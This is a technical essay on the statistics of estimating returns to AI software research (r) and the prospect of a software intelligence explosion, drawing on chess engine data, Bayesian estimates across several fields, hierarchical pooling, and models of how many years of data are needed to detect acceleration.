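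The difference matters for a software intelligence explosion because the simplest model holds compute fixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares the 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with a gain of only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations. Holding compute constant lowers growth from 1.25 to 0.63 log points a year and, with the same staff growth, lowers r from 1.4 to 0.7. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer.

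This lower rate may not be a good forecast either. Forethought points out that innovations which work only at large scale would have been undetectable at 10^18 operations, so researchers with today's compute might have more to find. The few large steps in the record provide little evidence of how many such innovations remain.

### The 2020 jump in computer chess

The chess engine Stockfish has a much more detailed record. Erdil and colleagues derived their 255 measurements of its efficiency from Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, using an estimate of how much stronger the program becomes when it runs faster. They counted a gain of 99 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day on Fishtest, a shared system for testing proposed changes to the program.

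In 2020, Stockfish's developers introduced NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates chess positions, and efficiency jumped. Such a jump is almost impossible under a standard model with a steady trend and normally distributed shocks. Fitting that model can bias the estimates of λ and β, because the fit shifts them to make the jump less improbable.

Erdil and colleagues therefore used a heavy-tailed model, in which very large shocks are rare but not negligible. The shocks follow a stable distribution, whose parameter α controls how common extreme values are. The distribution is normal when α is 2. For lower values of α, the probability of a large positive shock is roughly proportional to its size raised to the power −α. With an α of 1.5, for example, a shock ten times as large is about 32 times as rare. They also assumed that jumps could only be improvements.

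This model produced the r of 0.825 (standard error 0.15), which contrasts with the growth-rate ratio of 2.4. It also produced the p-value of 0.004 for an effect of research input.

As a further test, Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. They compared its predictions with those of a version in which research input has no effect. Including research input raised the log-likelihood of the later data by 2.79, making those data about 16 times as probable. Erdil and colleagues call this a slight advantage.

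The 80% split was chosen so that the NNUE jump would fall in the first part. When the jump fell in the second part, both versions had been fitted to data without a jump and had an α close to 2. The comparison then depended mainly on which version happened to have the smaller α and therefore gave the jump a higher probability.

One observation can dominate such a test. Suppose two models both assume normal shocks, but one has a standard deviation 10% larger than the other. A single jump of ten standard deviations under the narrower model would favour the wider one by about 8.6 in log-likelihood, three times the advantage that research input gave across all the later Stockfish data.

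Even the heavy-tailed model may allow for too few large jumps, since histories simulated from the fitted model seldom contained one like that of 2020. Erdil and colleagues also show that two similar ways of adding random shocks to the law of motion can give substantially different estimates of r. The data contain only one large jump, so they provide little evidence about which kind of randomness is correct.

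Still, chess probably depends less on a single step than language models do. If NNUE contributed one doubling of efficiency and the rest of the growth came in tiny steps, NNUE supplied about 11% of the growth over 11 years, and the effective number of innovations is about 76.

### When the decade lacks a large step

Suppose small innovations raise efficiency by 0.6 log points a year, and large ones, each worth 3 log points (a 20-fold gain), arrive at random once every 20 years on average. Efficiency then grows by an average of 0.75 log points a year in the long run. If research input grows by 0.70 log points a year, the long-run ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 1.07.

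| Large steps in the decade | Probability | Efficiency growth per year | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| One | 30% | 0.9 | 1.29 |
| Two or more | 9% | 1.2 or more | 1.71 or more |

The average over many decades is correct, but most decades give a ratio below one. An analyst who studied a typical decade would underestimate r, while one who chose a field because of a recent breakthrough would probably overestimate it.

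An analyst cannot detect the missing step from the usual confidence interval. If growth from small innovations varies by only 0.1 from year to year, a decade without a large step gives a 95% interval for efficiency growth of about 0.53 to 0.67. The ratio then appears to lie between 0.76 and 0.96, a range that excludes the true value, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that r is below one. In a decade with one large step, the interval for the ratio contains the true value but is much wider, running from about 0.3 to 2.3.

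The bootstrap has the same problem, because it can only resample steps that happened. If the data contain no large step, no repetition will contain one. If they contain one, about 37% of repetitions leave it out, 37% include it once and the rest include it at least twice. The results then depend mostly on how often that observation appears.

Heavy tails also make averages converge more slowly. With normal shocks, halving the error of an average takes four times as much data. With shocks from a stable distribution, it takes eight times as much if α is 1.5 and 64 times as much if α is 1.2. The variance is infinite whenever α is below 2, so the usual standard error has no finite value to estimate.

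The record for language models ends in 2023, so it may have missed a large step of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the later move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Adding a tenfold step to an 11-year record would raise efficiency growth by 0.21 log points a year and r by 0.24. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, capability scores began rising faster in 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, although those scores reflect compute as well as software.

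### Small gains that nobody lists

Lists of innovations over-represent ideas that have names and papers. Thousands of small decisions about which web pages to keep, how to mix sources and how to tune a training run could add up to a large gain without appearing on any list. If so, progress would be smoother than the lists suggest, and past growth would be a better guide to r.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Ho finds this plausible, partly because model designs have changed too little to explain the measured gains. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho notes that tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although their designs are fairly similar. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets.

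*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares the gains from better data with those from better training methods. The researchers chose a published training method and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10^19 operations. They judged the models on ten fairly easy tests instead of loss, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. At the largest scale, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better training methods gave a 3.7-fold gain.

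Improving data and methods together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying their separate results would predict. The researchers found that data and methods contributed mostly independently to test scores, but their effects on compute do not seem to simply multiply.

The experiment supports the idea that data matter but does not show that data gains arrive smoothly. Each year's dataset resulted from many decisions, and the experiment measured only their combined effect. One newer dataset, the Pile, did worse than the 2019 one, possibly because its scientific papers, code and legal documents helped little on these tests.

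Gains from better data may also shrink as models grow. The researchers suggest that small models need carefully selected data because they have little capacity, while large models can learn from almost anything useful. Forethought cites a study that found filtering data helps when compute is low, but no filtering is best when there is enough compute.

The table shows how much small gains could raise the effective number of innovations. "Tiny steps" are small enough to add nothing to the variance.

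| Assumption | Transformer's share of log gains | Effective number | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 | 72% | 1.8 | 75% |
| The same, plus a 12-fold data gain in tiny steps | 55% | 3.1 | 57% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 68% | 1.9 | 72% |
| The same, with a sevenfold gain from mixture-of-experts | 60% | 2.3 | 66% |
| Transformer worth 60-fold out of 22,000-fold, the rest in tiny steps | 41% | 6.0 | 41% |

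The fourth row uses one of two later estimates that Forethought cites for mixture-of-experts models, whose advantage also seems to grow with scale. The last row uses Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of the Transformer's contribution. Even in that row, an r of 1.15 would have a standard error of 0.47.

The largest innovation's share limits the effective number, so adding small gains can raise it only so far. For the effective number to reach ten, no innovation can supply more than 32% of the total. If the Transformer gave a 352-fold gain, meeting that condition would require total progress of at least a hundred-millionfold. The case for smooth progress therefore depends mainly on the Transformer having contributed less than the extrapolation suggests.

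Amodei's list of frequent small improvements is evidence for smoother progress inside companies, but some of those improvements may not be software progress in the relevant sense. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of a company that buys more chips, which then spend more time waiting for each other until its engineers fix the problem. The fix is useful, but it only makes each chip as productive as it was before the purchase. Counting both the extra chips and the fix would count the same gain twice.

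The same post estimates that improvements to core algorithms since 2018, other than the Transformer itself, have given less than a tenfold gain. It checks this against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests and costs about 600 times less to train. The post suggests that this saving could come from a sixfold gain in hardware, fivefold in algorithms, 2.5-fold in engineering and eightfold in data. If this guess is right, data improved considerably, and the saving can be explained without a long series of unknown algorithms.

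### Experiments that would distinguish steps from smooth progress

The most useful test would compare LSTMs and Transformers at larger scales. According to the fitted curves, a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10^20 operations using about a hundredth of the compute. If the gap were only 26-fold, as it was in the small experiments, the Transformer's advantage would have stopped growing. In that case, if tiny steps made up all of the 22,000-fold total except the contributions of the Transformer and Chinchilla, the effective number of innovations would be about eight.

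Repeating the data experiment with far more compute would show whether data gains survive at the scale of leading models. The new experiment would also need to test harder skills, such as programming, and include datasets with synthetic and expert-written material. To learn whether the gains come gradually or in a few large steps, researchers would have to test the individual changes that went into each dataset as well as the finished datasets.

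Laboratories could provide better evidence from their own records. They would need the date they adopted each change and the compute it saved at several scales. They would also have to retest groups of changes together, since the gains from separate changes can overlap as much as they did in the small Transformers. An analyst could then calculate the effective number of innovations directly, including the small ones that never appear in a paper.

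## Prior assumptions and pooling across fields

Until laboratories release records of that kind, an analyst will often have only the average growth rate of a field's progress over a decade or two. A Bayesian analysis can still estimate r from that one number, because the prior makes some values of λ, β and the other constants more plausible than others. An analyst can also pool several fields, so that evidence from chess or computer vision informs the estimate for language models.

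### Four fields with one observation each

Erdil and colleagues applied the Bayesian method to four fields. For each, they took a single doubling time from earlier research and measured research input by the number of authors publishing on the subject. One of the fields was SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once.

| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Period | Growth-rate ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
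|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

They wanted a prior with little influence on the answer, so they gave λ and β separate half-Cauchy distributions, which have the density 2/(π(1 + x²)) for positive x. This distribution has a median of 1 and a very long upper tail, and its middle 90% runs from 0.078 to 12.7. Since r is λ divided by β, its own prior density is

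(4/π²) × ln r/(r² − 1)

The median of this prior is also 1, and its middle 90% runs from 0.027 to 37.5. Before seeing any data, the analyst therefore thinks r is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, and the range covers a factor of about 1,400. A single observation cuts that to a factor of 3 for computer vision and 13 for linear programming. The probability that r is above one rises from 50% to somewhere between 75% and 95% for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and to more than 95% for SAT solvers. (An r above one has no special significance for SAT solvers, which don't do research on themselves.)

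The separate exponents remain very uncertain. In computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, and the median β of 0.99 is almost the same as the prior's. The median λ is above one in all four fields, which would mean that doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic and attribute them partly to the shortage of data, though they hope the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone.

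### How much of the narrowing comes from the data

We can see what the single observation contributes by solving the law of motion without its random shocks. Suppose research input grows at a steady rate g_I for T years, and set A to 1 at the start. The solution is

A(T)^β = 1 + m(e^(λg_I T) − 1)

where m is the pace of progress at the start, as a multiple of the steady-path pace rg_I. If m is 1, the field is on its steady path from the first day and r equals the growth-rate ratio. But nobody has measured m, and for any positive r there is some m that fits the data exactly. The growth rate and the law of motion therefore can't rule out any value of r by themselves. The narrowing also requires a prior for m.

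Erdil and colleagues also gave m a half-Cauchy prior, with a small adjustment when β is below one. This follows from their time scale, which they chose so that steady exponential growth in both series would be typical under the prior. In effect, the prior is centred on the growth-rate ratio.

How much this matters depends on the field. Suppose β is 1. For r to be as low as 0.5 in computer vision, progress in 2012 would need to have been about 440 times faster than the steady pace. The prior puts the probability of a multiple that large at only 0.14%, and almost any sensible prior would rule it out. In linear programming, a starting pace 7.5 times the steady one would be enough to make r that low, and the prior puts the probability of that at 8%.

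The difference arises because efficiency doubled 13 times in the computer vision record and only three times in the linear programming one. The effect of the starting pace fades as growth accumulates, roughly according to

r ≈ g_A/g_I − (ln m)/(βg_I T)

If progress started at three times the steady pace, r would fall from 1.45 to 1.28 in computer vision but from 1.51 to 0.89 in linear programming. If it started at a third of the steady pace, r would rise to 1.62 in computer vision and 2.21 in linear programming. The published intervals are also narrower in the fields where efficiency doubled more often.

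The data mostly determine the estimate for computer vision, provided the law of motion is right. In linear programming, the assumed time scale determines much of the estimate. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale matters a good deal when there is only one observation, because the analysis tends to attribute progress slower than the assumed pace to diminishing returns, which lowers r.

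The intervals also depend on the assumption that the law of motion and the observation are correct. Jones designed the law for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. As Ho and Whitfill point out, it puts no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so a sudden enormous increase in researchers would produce enormous progress almost at once. Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits what extra research can achieve, but it is harder to estimate, and one growth rate isn't enough to determine which version is better.

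The observation for SAT solvers is especially weak. Erdil and colleagues relied on a paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and combined it with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware. "At least as much" gives a minimum rate of progress, but they treated it as an exact measurement. The interval of 1.28 to 6.90 does not account for this uncertainty.

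Even so, they prefer the Bayesian method to the growth-rate ratio when data are scarce. This seems right, since the ratio depends on the same law of motion and gives no uncertainty interval.

### Two estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models. They counted papers instead of authors, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. For language models, they used papers that the OpenAlex database labels as both natural language processing and deep learning.

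The median estimate of r for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The median for reinforcement learning is above one but below the median for language models, and its interval also includes one. Language models are the only one of the three fields where the estimated r is fairly clearly above the threshold of one.

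Their second estimate for language models uses no prior. It covers OpenAI from November 2022 to 2025 and assumes that software efficiency grew at a constant rate. Dividing efficiency growth of 1.1 log points a year by 1.15, the growth of their combined measure of staff and compute, gives an r of 0.96. This is about half the estimate from papers and, unlike that estimate, falls below the threshold.

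The prior probably has little to do with the gap. If efficiency also grew by 1.1 a year in the first calculation, an r of 1.89 corresponds to research input growth of about 0.58, half the growth rate of OpenAI's staff and compute combined. The 90% interval based on paper counts excludes 0.96 because it is calculated as if the number of papers measured research effort correctly.

Neither estimate allows for the fixed supply of compute in a software intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill cut r to a third for this reason, using a simple case in which research effort is proportional to K^ε L^(1−ε), where K is compute, L is labour and ε, the weight on compute, is two-thirds. An explosion then requires (1 − ε)r > 1, so r has to be above 3. Only the very top of the interval for language models is that high.

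### Ranges based on judgement

Some forecasters start from a statistical estimate and adjust it for what it leaves out. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Step | Change | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
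| Post-training methods add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | judgement | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two doubling times for image recognition, nine months from Epoch AI and 16 months from OpenAI. The OpenAI figure holds performance fixed, which Davidson and Houlden consider closer to a world with fixed hardware. The factor of two is a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity.

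The final distribution for r is log-uniform from 0.4 to 3.6, meaning that equal proportional ranges within those limits get equal probability and values outside them get none. The probability that r is above one is 58%. Given the uncertainty in the computer vision estimate, a range this wide allows a typical error of only about 27% in each of the five adjustments, if those errors are independent. That seems optimistic, because several of the adjustments are guesses.

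This r is also a slightly different quantity because it already includes a discount for fixed compute. Applying the (1 − ε) correction to it would make the same adjustment twice.

In Forethought's 2025 paper, Eth and Davidson compared doubling times with input growth in several fields. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4, with no central value. Davidson and Houlden state that both papers draw heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, so the overlap between the ranges is not independent confirmation.

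### Pooling the fields

Hierarchical pooling treats each field's r as one draw from a wider population of fields. Let y_i be the estimate of ln r for field i, and s_i its standard error. The model is

y_i = ln r_i + error, with standard deviation s_i

ln r_i = μ + field difference, with standard deviation τ

If τ is small, the fields are alike and each one says a lot about the others. The best estimate for a field is then a compromise between its own data and the common average:

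ln r_i ≈ (1 − B_i)y_i + B_i μ, where B_i = s_i²/(s_i² + τ²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the average. The pull, B_i, is strongest for the noisiest fields.

We can apply this to the four fields above plus chess, where r is 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. A 90% interval is 3.29 standard errors wide, so the standard error of ln r for computer vision is ln(2.420/0.821)/3.29, or 0.33. For chess it is roughly 0.15/0.825, or 0.18.

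First, suppose all five fields share one r. Weighting each y_i by w_i = 1/s_i² gives an average of 0.077, or an r of 1.08, with chess supplying 64% of the weight. The weighted squared distances from that average add up to Q = 8.69. If the fields really shared one r, Q would average 4, the number of fields minus one. The standard random-effects method attributes the excess to real differences:

τ² = (Q − 4)/(Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 4.69/25.9 = 0.18

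This makes τ about 0.43, so fields typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.5. Recalculating the average with weights of 1/(s_i² + τ²) gives μ = 0.306, with a standard error of 0.273. The pooled r is therefore 1.36, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 2.3.

| Field | Published r | Standard error of ln r | Weight in the average | Pull towards the average (B) | Pooled r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
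| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.33 | 26% | 37% | 1.41 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.63 | 13% | 69% | 1.42 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 0.51 | 17% | 59% | 2.01 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.77 | 10% | 77% | 1.29 |
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.18 | 35% | 15% | 0.89 |

The interval of 0.8 to 2.3 is for the typical field. A new field would also differ from the typical one, so the standard deviation of its ln r is √(0.18 + 0.273²), or 0.51, which gives a 95% range for r of 0.5 to 3.7.

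Even that range treats τ as known, although five fields provide very little information about it. A common correction replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 3.18, which widens the range to between 0.27 and 6.8. If all the fields shared one r, a Q of at least 8.69 would still occur about 7% of the time, so τ could be zero, but it could also be as high as 1.5. The range for a new field would be 0.8 to 1.4 with a τ of zero and about 0.06 to 38 with a τ of 1.5, which is nearly as wide as the half-Cauchy prior. A fully Bayesian analysis would need a prior for τ, and with so few fields the result would depend heavily on that prior.

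A pooled estimate should normally include both the uncertainty within each source and the disagreement between sources. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth by averaging the estimates and separately averaging their uncertainties, which leaves out the disagreement between them. The four growth rates are 0.09, 0.92, 0.99 and 1.17 log points a year, but the pooled distribution would be just as wide in proportional terms if they were all the same. Including the disagreement would widen it by about a third.

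### Whether the fields are comparable

The calculation assumes that the fields are exchangeable, meaning that an analyst who hadn't seen the estimates would have no reason to expect a higher r in one field than in another. The fields can differ, but r must mean the same thing in each.

That is doubtful, because r depends on the units of efficiency. If an analyst measured efficiency by A² instead of A, every doubling would count as two and r would double. The computer vision figure is based on the compute needed for training, while the reinforcement learning figure is based on how much practice a system needs. The chess figure depends on counting 99 Elo points as one doubling. If a doubling were worth 82 points, the same improvement in play would count as more doublings, and r for chess would be almost exactly one.

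Research input differs too. The chess estimate counts tests of proposed changes, which computers run, whereas the other four count human authors.

The pooled answer also depends heavily on which fields the analyst includes. The last two rows below each add one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for language models. The estimate from staff and compute has no published interval, so the calculation uses the same proportional interval as for the estimate from papers.

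| Fields in the pool | Pooled r | 95% interval | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.36 | 0.79–2.32 | 0.43 |
| Without SAT solvers | 0.97 | 0.72–1.31 | 0 |
| Without chess | 1.73 | 1.08–2.77 | 0 |
| Computer vision and reinforcement learning | 1.47 | 0.83–2.60 | 0 |
| All five plus language models (papers) | 1.44 | 0.91–2.30 | 0.41 |
| All five plus language models (staff and compute) | 1.22 | 0.81–1.84 | 0.32 |

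Leaving out SAT solvers lowers the pooled r to just below one, while leaving out chess raises it enough that the interval excludes one. In both cases the estimated difference between fields drops to zero, which makes the intervals too narrow. The SAT figure, which strongly influences the pooled r, comes from a remark about hardware.

#### Errors that the fields share

Pooling reduces errors only if they differ between fields. The four one-observation estimates share a law of motion, a database of authors and a prior for the starting pace. If progress in all four fields started at three times the steady pace, perhaps because researchers tend to study fields that have just had a breakthrough, the pooled r of 1.36 would be about 18% too high, and the true figure would be 1.15. Adding more fields with the same problem wouldn't reduce this error.

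The published estimates also reuse the same evidence. Anson Ho worked on both sets of Bayesian estimates, and both probably rely on the same trend in computer vision efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's range also starts from that trend. Pooling all three as separate studies would count one measurement three times.

Erdil and colleagues warn against choosing a prior with the data already in mind, since the analysis then uses the evidence twice. For example, someone who took the five-field range as a prior for computer vision and then updated on the computer vision data would count that data twice. The prior should come from the other four fields.

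#### The cases for and against pooling

The best argument for pooling is that ignoring other fields is also an assumption, equivalent to setting τ to infinity, as if the returns in one kind of software were no evidence about the returns in another. The half-Cauchy prior puts a 5% probability on an r above 37.5, but the highest median in any of these fields is 3.54. If the fields are exchangeable, the pooled estimates will be closer to the truth on average than the separate ones. The gain is largest where the data are weakest, as in reinforcement learning, which has only a four-year record. There, pooling narrows the 90% interval from 0.46–3.67 to about 0.74–2.75, if we take τ as known.

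The argument against pooling is that it bases the estimate for a field with poor data mostly on other fields, which may not resemble it. In the pooled estimate for linear programming, only 23% of the weight is on linear programming's own data. If SAT solvers really do have unusually high returns, pooling makes their estimate less accurate and raises the estimates for the other fields. An analyst could pool only similar fields, but the set has just two machine-learning fields, which is too few to estimate how much such fields differ.

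For language models, pooling helps less than a better measure of research effort would. Pooling lowers the estimate of r from 1.89 to 1.70 when effort is measured by papers, and raises it from 0.96 to 1.09 when effort is measured by laboratory staff and compute. Both pooled estimates are above one, the second only because of evidence from other kinds of software, and they still differ by a factor of about 1.6.

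## How many more years of data would settle the question

An analyst could wait for a longer record instead of borrowing evidence from other fields. How much each extra year helps depends on whether errors cancel out over time or build up.

### How precision improves with the length of the record

Suppose an analyst measures ln A m times a year for T years, and each measurement misses a straight trend line by an independent error with a standard deviation of s. The variance of the fitted slope is s² divided by the sum of the squared distances between the dates and the middle of the record. There are mT dates, with an average squared distance of about T²/12, so the standard error of the growth rate is

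s√(12/(mT³))

The standard error therefore falls in proportion to T^(−3/2). Doubling the length of the record divides the standard error by 2.8, because there are twice as many measurements and they span twice as much time. Measuring more often also helps if the errors are independent, but it would take eight times as many measurements within the original period to match the gain from doubling its length.

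Now suppose the errors are shocks to efficiency itself. Each year brings a random shock with a standard deviation of u, which permanently raises or lowers ln A. The best estimate of growth is then the total rise divided by T. The shocks add u²T to the variance of the total rise, so the standard error of the growth rate is

√(u²T)/T = u/√T

Doubling the length of the record divides the standard error by only 1.4. Measuring more often doesn't reduce it. If the analyst splits each year into quarters, each quarter's shock has a quarter of the yearly variance, and the four shocks add up to the same yearly shock.

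*On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (Merton, 1980) derived this result for share prices. Over the 52 years in Merton's data, American shares returned about 8% a year more than Treasury bills, with a standard deviation of about 20.4%. Even if the true average never changed, the standard error of the estimate would be 20.4/√52, or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 2.6% to 13.7%. Daily prices would give the same interval as annual ones, although by Merton's calculation they give an estimate of the variability of returns that is about 19 times as precise.

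An analyst with monthly data on AI could likewise learn how much luck affects progress, and so roughly how many more years of data are needed, but would learn little more about the average rate of growth.

AI data probably contain both kinds of error. A mistake in one model's test score or compute estimate is mostly unrelated to mistakes in the next model's, but a lucky discovery raises efficiency permanently unless later progress slows to compensate. If a few very large steps account for most of the progress, precision improves even more slowly than the 1/√T rule implies.

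### Years needed to place r above or below one

If a ten-year record gives ln r a standard error of 0.34, the 95% interval for r runs from the estimate divided by 1.95 to the estimate multiplied by 1.95. A standard error of this size is typical of the published estimates. The 90% credible intervals that Chan and colleagues quote for computer vision and language models imply standard errors of 0.32 and 0.33.

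If the true r is 1.2, ln r is 0.182. For an interval centred on 1.2 to just exclude one, the standard error has to fall to 0.182/1.96, or 0.093, which is 3.66 times smaller than 0.34. The record must therefore last

10 × 3.66^(2/3) ≈ 24 years with independent errors

10 × 3.66² ≈ 134 years with accumulating shocks

Ten of those years have already passed, so the remaining wait is 14 or 124 years. But if r is 2, about ten years of data are enough under either rule.

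An analyst who waited exactly that long would have only a 50% chance of excluding r = 1, because half of all estimates fall below the true value. For an 80% chance, the true ln r must be 2.80 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The table gives the total length of record needed, in years.

| True r | Independent errors: interval just excludes one | Independent errors: 80% chance | Accumulating shocks: interval just excludes one | Accumulating shocks: 80% chance |
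|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 46 | 58 | 970 | 1,980 |
| 1.2 | 24 | 30 | 134 | 273 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 19 |

The same number of years is needed when r is below one. An r of 0.83 is as hard to distinguish from one as an r of 1.2, and an r of 0.5 is as easy to distinguish from one as an r of 2.

Errors in the two series may also shrink at different rates as years of data are added. Suppose errors in efficiency growth contribute 0.30 to the standard error of ln r after ten years and scatter independently, while errors in research input growth contribute 0.15 and accumulate. If r is 1.2, an analyst would need about 35 years of data to rule out r = 1. Research input would account for only 20% of the variance after ten years but 75% after 35, because its error shrinks much more slowly. Efficiency growth is the main source of uncertainty today, but it would not necessarily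 remain so.

#### Errors that time does not remove

Some errors stay the same size however long the record gets. If staff numbers grow 10% faster than true research effort every year, the estimate of ln r is about 0.10 too low whether the record covers ten years or a hundred. A shared error in the efficiency data can have the same effect.

The total standard error can never fall below f, the typical size of this permanent error, so more years of data cannot distinguish r from one if r is close enough to one.

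| Permanent error in ln r (f) | Smallest r whose interval could ever exclude one | Smallest r with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.75 |
| 0.34 | 1.95 | 2.59 |

Even a small permanent error increases the years of data needed. If f is 0.05 and the total standard error after ten years is still 0.34, an 80% chance of excluding r = 1 when the true value is 1.2 requires 40 years of data instead of 30 if errors are independent, and about 650 instead of 273 if shocks accumulate. If f is 0.10, no amount of data gives an 80% chance.

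The true f may well be larger than that. Ho and Whitfill's two estimates for language models, 1.89 from paper counts and 0.96 from laboratory staff and compute, differ by 0.68 on a log scale. Half of that gap, 0.34, is as large as the entire standard error in the worked example, and another decade of counting papers would not close the gap.

Chan and colleagues describe another error of this kind. Compute and software have grown together throughout the record, so some of the progress that analysts attribute to better software may have depended on having more compute. If so, past estimates of r are too high for a world in which compute stops growing. Another ten years of data would have the same problem if both kept growing.

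### Telling steady progress from accelerating progress

An observer could also skip estimating r and watch for the acceleration directly once AI does all the research. Li and colleagues (October 2026) calculate how long it would take to detect under nearly ideal conditions.

In their model, software improves in separate steps, which they call ideas. Each idea multiplies A by the same factor, and the wait for the next one is random. If r is one, ideas arrive at a constant average rate. If r is above one, each idea raises the arrival rate of later ones by a fixed proportion, and the logarithm of the rate rises by ℓ each time. When an idea multiplies A by 1 + h,

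ℓ = (λ − β) × ln(1 + h)

The observer records the first n waiting times and then decides whether progress is steady or accelerating. Li and colleagues work out the smallest n for which the chance of a wrong answer is at most 5% in both cases. When ℓ is small, it is approximately

n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

They call this the cube-root law because n is the cube root of a constant divided by ℓ². After k ideas, the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen by kℓ, and the next waiting time provides evidence proportional to (kℓ)². Adding this up over n ideas gives roughly ℓ²n³/3. The observer needs a fixed total amount of evidence, so n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ². The precision of a fitted trend depends on T³ for the same reason, since the latest observations are the most informative.

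The table uses λ − β = 0.39, which makes r about 1.39, and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the explosion | Share of the expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| Twofold | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
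| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

If each idea doubles efficiency, the observer needs to see nine ideas to settle the question. By then efficiency has risen 512-fold, progress is about 11 times as fast as at the start, and only about 9% of the expected time to the explosion remains. If progress consists of many small ideas, the observer can settle the question much earlier, because the random waits between ideas average out.

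Nine ideas are enough only because an r of 1.39 is well above the threshold. If each idea doubles efficiency and β is 1, the formula gives about 12 ideas for an r of 1.2 and 24 for an r of 1.07. Those 24 doublings would amount to a 16-million-fold gain in efficiency.

#### How much the observer already knows

Real observers would do worse, because the model's observer has information that nobody has in reality. The observer sees every idea the moment it arrives, knows the initial arrival rate, and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it were happening. The acceleration also starts with the first observation, so the observer doesn't have to work out when it began. All ideas in the model are the same size, and compute plays no part.

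Li and colleagues suggest, without a full proof, that an observer who didn't know the initial rate would need about 1.59 times as many ideas. In the doubling-sized case, that is about 14 ideas, which would leave only 2% of the expected time. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of ideas guarantees a useful test. An observer who repeated the test after every idea would need even more ideas, because avoiding false alarms would require a stricter standard of evidence.

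The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because a real observer could use evidence other than arrival times, such as what researchers inside a laboratory know about why progress has sped up.

Even an observer who knows every constant in the model can't predict the date precisely. In the doubling-sized case, the time left is on average 4.2 times the current expected wait for a doubling, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. Li and colleagues calculate that a government that needs 12 months to respond and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while the expected wait is at least 5.6 months. In their example the wait starts at 4.5 months, so the government would have to start before the first observation.

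#### When no explosion has happened yet

Waiting to see whether an explosion happens would also be a slow way to learn that r is below one. Li and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to the credible interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and get a 74% probability that r is above one. If r is above one and AI already does all the research, there is still a 15% chance that the explosion takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten.

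Someone who checked only whether an explosion had happened would lower the probability that r is above one from 74% to about 30% after five years without one, and to about 18% after ten. Tracking the growth rate as well would speed this up, but it would help less in the cases where an explosion is slow to arrive, because r is then barely above one and the growth rate hardly changes.

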